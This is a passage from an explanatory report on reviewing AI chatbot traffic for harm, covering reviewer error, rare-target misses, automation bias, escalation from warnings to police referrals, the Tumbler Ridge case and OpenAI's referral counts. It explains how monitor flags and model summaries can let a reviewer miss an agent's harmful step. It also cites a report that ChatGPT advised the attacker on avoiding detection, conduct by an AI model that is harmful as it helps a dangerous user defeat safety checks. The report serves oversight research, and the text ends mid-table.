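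Averages over longer periods can hide short bursts. If a campaign adds 700 harmful exchanges on one day, the average for that week doubles from 100 to 200 a day, but the 30-day average rises only to about 123. Someone reading a monthly report could easily mistake that for normal variation.

A longer cycle also delays action. If reviewers read everything at the end of the period, a harmful exchange goes unread for an average of 3.5 days in a weekly cycle and 15 days in a monthly one. In a monthly cycle, about 3,000 harmful exchanges would take place before anyone read the first. If the operator deletes text after seven days, a monthly review can cover only the last week.

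The two purposes of review call for different schedules. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring exchanges every day, because the later they find a problem, the fewer people they can help. They can collect the random sample in small daily portions and combine it over a month or more, because one day's portion is too small to show much. Some checks should run after specific events instead of on a fixed schedule. Pinterest, for example, tests its labelling model against expert labels whenever that model changes, because recall differed by more than 10 percentage points between models.

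## How well people judge what they review

Reviewers make mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a low error rate can badly distort a sample-based estimate that assumes their labels are correct. Suppose reviewers in the running example read 6,000 random exchanges in a month and wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless ones as harmful. They would report about 6 false cases, although a sample of that size contains only 0.6 real ones on average. The operator would estimate about 1,100 harmful exchanges a day when the true number is 100.

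A second reviewer can quickly correct most false alarms by rereading the few exchanges that the first marked harmful. Missed harm is harder to correct, because finding it would mean rereading thousands of exchanges that the first reviewer marked harmless.

### How often people agree

Real conversations come without an answer key, so researchers usually check whether people who label the same text agree. The percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who mark nearly everything harmless will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

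κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups, also on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa's own weakness is that it can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two reviewers label 200 exchanges and agree on 180. Kappa is 0.76 if each marks 60 exchanges harmful, but only 0.28 if each marks 15, although they agree 90% of the time in both cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement next to kappa and alpha for this reason.

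In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,275 difficult prompts. A classifier had given each prompt a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful, and many were framed as a story or role-play that obscured their purpose. On the 225 prompts that more than one person labelled, kappa was 0.55. If the labels were evenly split between harmful and harmless, that would mean agreement on about 78% of prompts. If the labellers were also equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 87% of the time. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of prompts.

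Production pipelines like Microsoft's often send reviewers the exchanges that a model couldn't settle. Agreement on a general sample of traffic may therefore overstate how consistent reviewers are on the cases they decide.

Some teams have reported much higher agreement. In *Code Red!* (2025), three of the paper's authors labelled 1,000 model responses to programming tasks after discussing definitions and choosing examples. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts first labelled 50 samples separately and then discussed them until they agreed. Other projects, such as *IndicSafe* (2026) on South Asian languages and *MHSafeEval* (2026) on replies from simulated counsellors, compared people's judgements with a model's.

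| Project | Who labelled | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ferrao and colleagues | people, on difficult prompts | kappa 0.55 |
| *GuardTrace-VL* | three experts | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 |
| *Code Red!* | three authors | alpha 0.95 |
| *IndicSafe* | people compared with GPT-4o | kappa 0.56 for ambiguous prompts, 0.71 for harmful instructions |
| *MHSafeEval* | two people, each compared with a model | kappa 0.33 and 0.39 |

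The last row shows why a single statistic isn't enough. One annotator and the model agreed on 86.8% of the counselling replies, yet kappa was only 0.33. The published percentages imply that the model agreed with the annotator on 75 of the 82 replies the annotator considered harmful, but on only 4 of the 9 the annotator considered harmless. A test set with so few harmless replies can't show how the model would treat ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless.

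High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two reviewers who mark every question about explosives as harmful will agree perfectly, but both will mislabel a mining engineer's legitimate question.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

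Training doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set with many cancers.

How often people miss a particular kind of target also seems to depend on how rare that kind is. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches for forbidden items in luggage in a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If this carries over to chat review, reviewers who see fraud every day might overlook a request about a biological weapon, even in a queue full of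 harmful exchanges.

People might miss more targets because they become worse at telling them from other items (lower sensitivity) or because they demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards a stricter criterion but no consistent change in sensitivity.

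A stricter criterion also reduces false alarms. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of harmful exchanges and wrongly marks 7% of harmless ones. In the standard model, which assumes the reviewer's impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, a criterion that raises misses to 30% would lower false alarms to about 0.8%. A manager who counted only false alarms would think the reviewer had improved.

The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others lacked data. Most studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and few went below 1%.

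*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, and that they can correct many of these mistakes themselves. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that in harder searches, people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even if they could correct their answers.

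### Whether the effect applies to reading chats

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at images. The closest experiments to chat review concern email. Kaspersky, a security company, describes one by Sawyer and Hancock in which malicious messages made up 1%, 5% or 20% of what each participant received. The rarer the attacks, the more often people missed them. The participants were 33 students who handled 300 emails each, so those in the 1% group saw only three attacks each. Sarno and Neider (2021) also found, in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, that a low share of phishing emails and a high workload can influence how people classify messages. Their participants detected phishing at close to chance level and were overconfident.

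The effect would carry over to chat review only if reviewers learned from experience that harm is rare and became stricter as a result. That may depend on feedback after each answer, which chat reviewers seldom get. In the visual experiments, the shift was larger when people received such feedback, probably because most of it confirmed that there was no target.

Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that ranged by small degrees from clearly one category to clearly another. When one category became rare, people began to include milder examples in it. Judging chats is often similar, because a reviewer has to decide how suspicious a request must be to count as harmful. A reviewer who rarely sees real abuse might therefore start to mark crude jokes as harassment. Because reviewers can err in either direction,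 an operator has to measure both misses and false alarms.

If chat reviewers behave like the participants in Wolfe's experiment, a better scorer would also make them more accurate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than 1% of the flags in the running example are correct, and reviewers might miss 30% of the harmful ones they read. At a rate of 0.01%, 47% of flags are correct, and reviewers might miss only 7%.

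### When reviewers see a model's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Reviewers risk it whenever they start from a model's finding, as they do at Microsoft, where they confirm or correct what the model found.

The bias can hide a judge model's mistakes from its operator. Suppose the judge mislabels 20 of 200 exchanges, and reviewers would notice all 20 mistakes if they didn't see its labels. If they do see the labels and accept half of the mistakes, the operator will record 10 errors and conclude that the judge is wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%. Statistical corrections that rely on the reviewers' labels will remove only half the error.

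Hiding the verdict prevents this. The annotators for *MHSafeEval*, for example, didn't know what the model had predicted. An operator can hide scores in the sample it uses for estimates and show them elsewhere to save reviewers time. Reviewers may still guess the verdict if a scorer selected every exchange in their queue, so the queue should include some random exchanges.

An operator can also test how much its reviewers depend on the score by hiding it for a random half of cases. If reviewers agree with the model 95% of the time when they see its score and 85% when they don't, showing the score changes about one decision in ten. To learn whether those decisions become better or worse, the operator needs cases with known answers, including some that the model got wrong.

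Models can help reviewers in ways other than giving a verdict. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024) used 50,000 comments that reviewers at Google had already judged to study whether a model should filter out harmless material, speed up action on clear violations, or show reviewers important context. Each use carries a different risk. If the model filters out a harmful comment, the reviewer never sees it and cannot disagree. Highlighting one suspicious sentence leaves the whole text visible, but the reviewer may read the rest less carefully.

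A model can agree with an expert almost as often as another person does. Ferrao and colleagues asked a domain expert, a second person and a model whether 100 descriptions of users' intentions were accurate enough to keep. The expert agreed with the second person on 80% of them and with the model on 74%. All three judged independently, so the result doesn't show how accurate the expert would be after reading the model's answer.

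### Inserting known cases

Airports in many countries project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. A chat operator can similarly test its reviewers by adding to their queue some exchanges that experts have already judged harmful. If it adds 10 a day, reviewers will see 300 in 30 days. If they catch 240, their recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The tests take up 5% of the review budget.

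Mixing test exchanges into the review queue measures how well reviewers judge what they receive, but not what the scorer missed or the proxy never recorded. Including difficult harmless cases also measures false alarms. The operator has to leave the tests out of its estimates of harm and make sure that nobody bans the fictional users in them.

Inserted cases may also help reviewers notice real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 extra images with a T into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones. They also spent longer on images without a target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

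The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the more often a letter appeared in the extra images, the more they improved at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that the extra images directed attention to familiar features and didn't make people search more items. A chat operator that inserts only crude requests for malware might therefore not help its reviewers find a patient, polite fraudster. The inserted cases should cover all the kinds of harm that matter, especially the rare ones, and the operator should replace them before reviewers start to recognise them.

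Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared inserted targets with double screening, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. The inserted targets raised the apparent prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers did not recommend a clinical trial. The double-screening condition had only seven pairs of initial observers, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. For chat review, extra false alarms may be acceptable if a second person checks every exchange that the first marks harmful.

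### Double review and written criteria

Double review reduces misses only if the two reviewers miss different things. If each independently misses 20% of harmful exchanges, only 4% will get past both. Results for rare targets are mixed. In one experiment by Wolfe's group, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues cite another experiment in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect.

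Even when reviewers' mistakes are independent, reading flags twice can find far fewer harmful exchanges than using the same time to read more flags once. Suppose a scorer produces 190 flags a day, 90 of them correct, and each reviewer misses 20% of the harmful exchanges they read. Reading every flag once finds 72 harmful exchanges, while reading a random half of the flags twice finds about 43. An operator that wants to find as many cases as possible should therefore read each flag once and reserve second readings for serious decisions and for a small sample that measures agreement.

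Written criteria with examples look promising, and reviewers in *Code Red!* and *GuardTrace-VL* agreed closely after discussing them. But neither project had a comparison group without them, and the reviewers were experts or had designed the study. Ferrao's labellers also had guidelines, yet their agreement reached only 0.55, probably because their prompts were much harder. *IndicSafe* shows that agreement depends on the subject, so an operator should calculate it separately for each policy. Low agreement on harassment, for example, may mean that the rule is too vague for more training to help until someone rewrites it.

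### Long agent transcripts

A reviewer reading a long record of an agent's work may run out of time before having to make a difficult judgement. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds about 500 tokens, the transcript would contain roughly 75,000 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take more than five hours. Reading 200 chat exchanges of 300 words each would take just over four hours, so a single transcript could use up the whole day's review budget.

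Reviewers who read only part of a transcript can miss the harm. If it occurs in one step of a 200-step transcript, a random selection of 20 steps has only a 10% chance of including it. Starting from a monitor's first flag is better, but Pramod and colleagues found that monitors often raise that flag during preparations, well before the harmful step. A reviewer who stops reading soon afterwards may conclude that the flag was false.

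A reviewer who relies on a model's summary of a transcript can miss what the summary leaves out. For example, "The agent updated the customer database and sent a report" could be accurate and still omit that the report went to an outside address. Linking each statement to the relevant step in the transcript helps the reviewer check those statements, but it doesn't reveal omissions. A monitoring team can measure omissions by planting a known harmful action in test transcripts and counting how often the summary mentions it and how often the reviewer finds it.

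### Project Lily and the people who rate chats

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to the International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarize what the user wanted and rate several versions of the reply from one to seven. They look for flattery, too many emojis and claims to human experience. For example, ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to...".

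The contractors who read ChatGPT transcripts review the quality of replies, separately from OpenAI's safety checks. They flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Their ratings can't replace a count of harmful exchanges, because a clear and suitably modest reply could earn a high rating even if the user needed it for a fraud.

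The two kinds of review also draw on different traffic. Consumers can turn off a setting to exclude future chats from quality review, but not from safety review. OpenAI leaves that setting off by default for business and education customers.

The contractors don't see usernames, but they may see a "user memories summary" with details from earlier chats and sometimes the user's location. OpenAI first runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and details that are personal only in context, particularly in short chats.

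Many users apparently don't expect people to read their chats, and some had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret. When Cox asked where OpenAI had told users this might happen, the company didn't answer at first and later pointed to a help page. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that under a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a company's duty to inform people doesn't depend on whether the recipient of their data can identify them.

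One contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour, noticeably more than similar content-moderation work usually pays, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. The contractor described the work as repetitive and said that the guidelines often changed and sometimes contradicted each other. Such changes can make a chatbot seem to improve or decline when only the standard has changed. An operator should therefore store the guideline version with every rating and have reviewers re-rate some old chats after each change.

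### Disturbing material and shift limits

Safety reviewers may have to read about child abuse, violence and suicide. A good risk score increases their exposure because it selects the worst material for review. If 60 of the 200 highest-scoring exchanges in the running example are harmful, four reviewers would each read about 15 harmful exchanges a day, or 300 in a month of 20 working days.

Researchers found that replacing the targets of hate speech with fictional characters significantly reduced reviewers' distress. This method may be less suitable for threats, because a reviewer sometimes needs to know whether the target is a real person who lives near the user. An operator could show the altered version first and let the reviewer open the original when the decision depends on it.

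Shift limits reduce how much disturbing material each person reads in a day, although the team still reads the same amount. They could also prevent mistakes caused by fatigue. Becker and colleagues suggest using inserted cases to notice when a reviewer's performance drops and they need a break, but detecting a drop is slow when few cases are inserted. An operator needs about 80 inserted cases in each half of the shift to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% in the first half to 60% in the second. At 10 cases a day across the team, that takes 16 days, or about 64 days to check each of four reviewers separately.

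The work can harm reviewers even while their recall stays high, so an operator shouldn't use test results alone to decide how long people may do it. The operator can limit each reviewer's hours and number of severe cases, and let reviewers switch to other work without having to show that their accuracy has fallen.

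## From a flag to a decision

Once an exchange has been judged harmful, someone has to decide what to do about the account. A wrong decision can do more damage than a wrong label, which distorts an estimate. A mistaken police report can send officers to an innocent person's home, and failing to make a necessary report can leave people in danger.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder lists the available measures in order of severity. The table gives a general version. An operator might not use every step, and may skip some when the danger is serious.

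| Step | Evidence it needs | Who usually decides | Cost of a wrong decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | the exchange looks harmless | a reviewer | an abuser carries on |
| Closer watching | one credible flag or several weak ones | software or a reviewer | staff read more of an innocent person's text |
| Warning | a probable breach that may be accidental | software or a reviewer | an honest user feels accused, or an abuser learns to be careful |
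| Slower or narrower access | repeated breaches, or a risk tied to one function | software, following a fixed rule | legitimate work stalls |
| Temporary suspension | strong signs of harm that staff still need to investigate | a reviewer, or software in urgent cases | a user loses access for days, and a deployer's customers may lose it too |
| Ban | a confirmed serious or repeated breach | a trained reviewer | an innocent user loses the account, or an abuser returns under a new name |
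| Report to the authorities | a credible danger to someone | senior staff with legal and psychological advice | police question a harmless person, or nobody warns a victim |

An operator can lift a suspension the next day, but it can't undo a police visit. Less obviously, a ban prevents the operator from monitoring the user. Closer monitoring keeps the evidence in one account but lets the user continue.

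A measure such as suspension can need much less evidence when the account belongs to an automated agent rather than a customer, because a mistake may do less harm. If a company wrongly suspends its own purchasing agent for an hour, some orders arrive late.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles threats of violence in ChatGPT. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for more detailed review. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones.

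Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In October 2026 OpenAI announced more steps between a refusal and a ban. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, and it plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason.

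### How sure an operator has to be

A threshold based on the review budget determines which exchanges people read. To decide what to do about an account, an operator has to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the user is an abuser, *F* the harm that a measure does to a harmless user, and *H* the harm it prevents if the user is an abuser. The measure does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and prevents an expected harm of *pH*, so it is worth taking when

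*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

Suppose a wrongful ban does 20 units of harm and banning a real abuser prevents 80. If the operator's only options are to ban or do nothing, it should ban when the probability of abuse is above 20%. The table adds two milder measures. All the harm values are invented.

| Measure | Harm to a harmless user | Harm prevented if the user is an abuser | Best choice when the probability of abuse is |
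| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 0 | 0 | below 3% |
| Warning | 1 | 30 | 3% to 12% |
| Temporary suspension | 5 | 60 | 12% to 43% |
| Ban | 20 | 80 | above 43% |

Each limit comes from applying the formula to the difference between one measure and the next. Compared with a suspension, a ban does 15 more units of harm if the user is harmless and prevents 20 more if the user is an abuser. The limit for a ban is therefore 15/(15 + 20), or a 43% probability of abuse. This is more than twice the probability that an operator should require if it can only ban or do nothing.

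The formula needs a realistic probability. For the earlier account with three flags in three exchanges, the first estimate of 73% would justify a ban, but the estimate of about 1%, which allowed for crime novelists, wouldn't even justify a warning.

For violence, the formula can give a threshold so low that the number of reports makes each correct one less useful. If a false police report does 1 unit of harm and a correct one prevents 1,000, the operator should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Among users at that threshold, about 1,000 reports would be false for every correct one. The police couldn't investigate them all carefully, so a correct report might prevent less harm. If it prevented only 100 units, the threshold would rise to about 1%. The right threshold for a police report therefore depends partly on how many other reports the police receive.

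### How queues delay urgent cases

Even a good decision rule fails if nobody reads the case in time. Suppose a change in traffic raises the number of flags in the running example from about 190 to 250 a day, while reviewers can still read only 200. The backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,500 after 30 days. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a new case then waits 7.5 days, and the wait grows by a quarter of a day each day.

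They could instead read the highest-scoring cases first. Suppose 10 of each day's 250 cases involve an urgent threat, and 9 of those 10 are among the 200 with the highest scores.

| After 30 days | In order of arrival | Highest score first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent cases read, out of 300 | 240 | 270 |
| Wait for a new urgent case | 7.5 days | less than a day for 9 in 10; reviewers may never reach the tenth |
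| Unread cases | 1,500 from the last six days | 1,500 with low scores from the whole month |

Reading by score is clearly better here, but it leaves unread the cases that the scorer underrates. An operator can limit this by reserving some reviews each day for the oldest cases, or by raising a case's priority the longer it waits. These rules change only which cases wait, so clearing the backlog still requires more reviewers or fewer flags. With 250 new cases arriving each day, a team that could read 300 a day would take 30 days to work through the 1,500 already waiting.

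### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. The Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* reported that the attacker killed two family members at home, then a teaching assistant and five students at a nearby school. The attacker died of a self-inflicted wound. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

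O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. The company banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

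Staff disagreed about that decision. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees took this as a sign of real danger and wanted to alert the authorities, but leaders decided against it.

Families and survivors allege in their lawsuits that the safety team recommended a referral, that company leaders vetoed it, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. In the quoted parts of his statement, Kwon doesn't address whether reviewers recommended a referral.

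The attacker also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the attacker, through the second account, on how to avoid being flagged again.

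O'Leary also described looser criteria for referrals, which allow for the possibility that a dangerous user won't mention a target, a method and a time in a chat. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

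O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the attack. If so, rechecking old bans under the new criteria could have led to a referral in time. The office of Canada's AI minister later said that OpenAI had reviewed past cases.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a public letter for failing to report the account. The legal and political response has continued:

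- Victims and relatives filed seven lawsuits in April. Another 30 plaintiffs joined in September, for a total of 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.
- British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September for negligence, for "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and over an allegedly defective product. It wants the company to pay for a new school.
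- The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the case. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company had asked a court to review the order.
- Canada's Parliament is considering Bill C-34. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) explains that it would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. It was not yet law at the end of September.

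### What failed in detection and what failed in the decision

OpenAI's software detected the first account about eight months before the attack, and people read its conversations. A more accurate classifier or a larger review budget would not have helped at that point, because the case had already reached the people who could act on it.

The failure there was in the decision, and the wording of the test probably contributed. A requirement for "imminent" planning depends on how soon an attack might happen, whereas the cost formula depends on how likely an attack is at all and how much harm it would do. A user with a substantial chance of attacking within a year could fall short of the test in June and still be far above a threshold set by the formula.

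Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed but did not require OpenAI to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

Detection did fail on the second account. OpenAI had banned a user whom staff already considered worrying, and the user returned without that history. If OpenAI had linked the accounts, reviewers would have seen that someone banned over violence had come back, which is evidence in itself. A referral in June would have made this failure less serious, because the police could have followed the person rather than the account.

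Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the local police already knew about the attacker from an encounter after a fire at the family home. Warnings are also easier to recognise afterwards. Mint reports that OpenAI staff debated roughly 10 cases at a meeting in summer 2025. One concerned a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school and uploaded a map of the school. OpenAI didn't report him, and the employees knew of no violence by him since.

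Outsiders can't check OpenAI's judgement because they haven't seen the full conversations. The police said every company they had asked for information had complied. But British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to show the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### Arguments for and against more police referrals

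Sharma argues that OpenAI knew something serious was happening and had a simple way to act on it. In its lawsuit, the province claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The argument rests on how much worse eight deaths are than a wasted police visit. OpenAI's own investigators made a similar case internally. Mint reports that they wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 the company typically made each year.

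Some referrals lead to action. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian-language article based on reporting in the German newspaper Bild, describes a man who told ChatGPT in detail how he would kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company told the FBI. A court gave him eight years of probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun. A referral can therefore bring protection, although nobody can tell whether he would have carried out the plan.

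The first argument against referring more users to the police is that some reports would be false. OpenAI has argued, according to Mint, that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Because real threats are rare, even an accurate process can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. A process that identifies 90% of them and wrongly reports 1 in 100,000 harmless users would send the police 45 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones.

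Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also objects to a private threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. He proposes instead that companies test their safeguards and document serious failures, and that a regulator inspect the evidence.

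Wider referral could also deter people from seeking help. OpenAI's April post notes that people use ChatGPT to express fear and anger and to talk about violence in personal terms. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop talking about them if they expected a police visit. The size of this effect is unknown, and it could increase violence if those people would otherwise have accepted help. OpenAI has treated self-harm separately from threats to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes an earlier policy of flagging self-harm conversations internally so that the user could be offered support.

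An operator can also contact someone close to the user. OpenAI notifies parents in rare cases of acute distress, and in April it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. Alerting these people is less drastic than calling the police but may not be reliable. According to a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, cited by CNA, parents often received alerts late or not at all when suicide, self-harm or eating disorders came up on teenagers' accounts.

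The case for wider referral to the police is strongest when trained staff have already reviewed a user and consider them dangerous. There are few such users, so reporting them wouldn't overwhelm the police. The case is much weaker for reports based on a classifier's score alone.

### Notice and appeals

A useful notice states which rule the operator thinks the user broke, what the operator has done and how to object. It helps an honest user correct a misunderstanding, which is why Microsoft usually contacts customers before suspending them. But quoting the exact message that triggered the flag also shows an abuser what to avoid. An operator can name the rule without describing the detector. If it has referred the case to the police, it may need to delay the notice to avoid alerting a suspect.

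OpenAI lets users appeal and reviews each appeal before confirming the outcome. Its April description doesn't include the number of appeals or the share that succeed. Someone other than the original reviewer should handle an appeal, preferably without seeing the first verdict.

Even full appeal statistics wouldn't give the error rate. Suppose an operator bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of the wrongly banned users appeal, as do 45 of the abusers. The operator restores the accounts of 40 innocent users and, by mistake, 5 abusers.

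| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Bans that were actually wrong | 10% |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 4.5% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 47% |

To measure how often its bans are wrong, an operator has to review a random sample of all of them again, including those nobody appealed. The share of bans reversed on appeal understates the error rate because many innocent users never appeal, and the share of appeals that succeed overstates it because innocent users appeal more often than abusers.

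### Published counts and what they leave out

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no breakdown.

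If the earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year is correct and OpenAI counted both the same way, the new rate is roughly 27 to 53 times as high. The looser criteria probably explain part of the increase, and more users, better detection or more threats could also have contributed.

The other figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Count | Period | Number | What it leaves out |
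| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement | July to September 2026 | more than 200 | how many cases staff considered, and how many of the people were dangerous |
| OpenAI's reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | how many different users they concerned |
| Government requests for the content of users' data | January to June 2026 | 146 | cases that OpenAI reported on its own initiative |
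| Emergency requests from governments | January to June 2026 | 28 | cases that OpenAI reported on its own initiative |

The child-safety reports are far more numerous partly because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report planned violence. The number of reports also exceeds the number of offenders, since OpenAI may send several about the same user or image.

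Authorities initiate government requests, so the number of requests doesn't show how readily OpenAI raises an alarm. Requests also don't always lead to disclosure. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

OpenAI's April description of its procedure doesn't include the number of bans for violence, so readers can't calculate what share of banned users the company reported. OpenAI's European *Transparency Report 2025*, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires, covers a period before the Tumbler Ridge attack, so it can't show what changed afterwards.

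OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. To show whether its threshold is sensible, the company would need to include how many cases staff investigated and what the police found when they followed up. It would also need independent experts to reread a random sample of the cases it chose not to refer, because the June 2025 mistake was in that group.

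## Evidence on how well the whole pipeline works

OpenAI's count of police referrals can't show how many dangerous users the company missed or whether any referral prevented an attack. Evidence about complete monitoring systems often has the same gaps. A scorer may do well on a test set and reviewers may agree with each other, but neither result shows that monitoring reduces fraud, hacking or violence.

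### What good evidence would need

A good evaluation would start from a known number of harmful cases, so that the operator could work out what share the system caught. It would compare the system with an alternative, such as the previous system or one without human review. It would also measure harm as well as flags, such as money stolen or networks broken into.

It would also cover the whole chain, because each stage loses some cases. The table follows one day's 100 harmful exchanges in the running example, using figures from earlier calculations. The proxy records 98.5% of the traffic, the scorer has 90% recall, and reviewers can read 200 flags and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they read.

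| Harmful exchanges left after each stage | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
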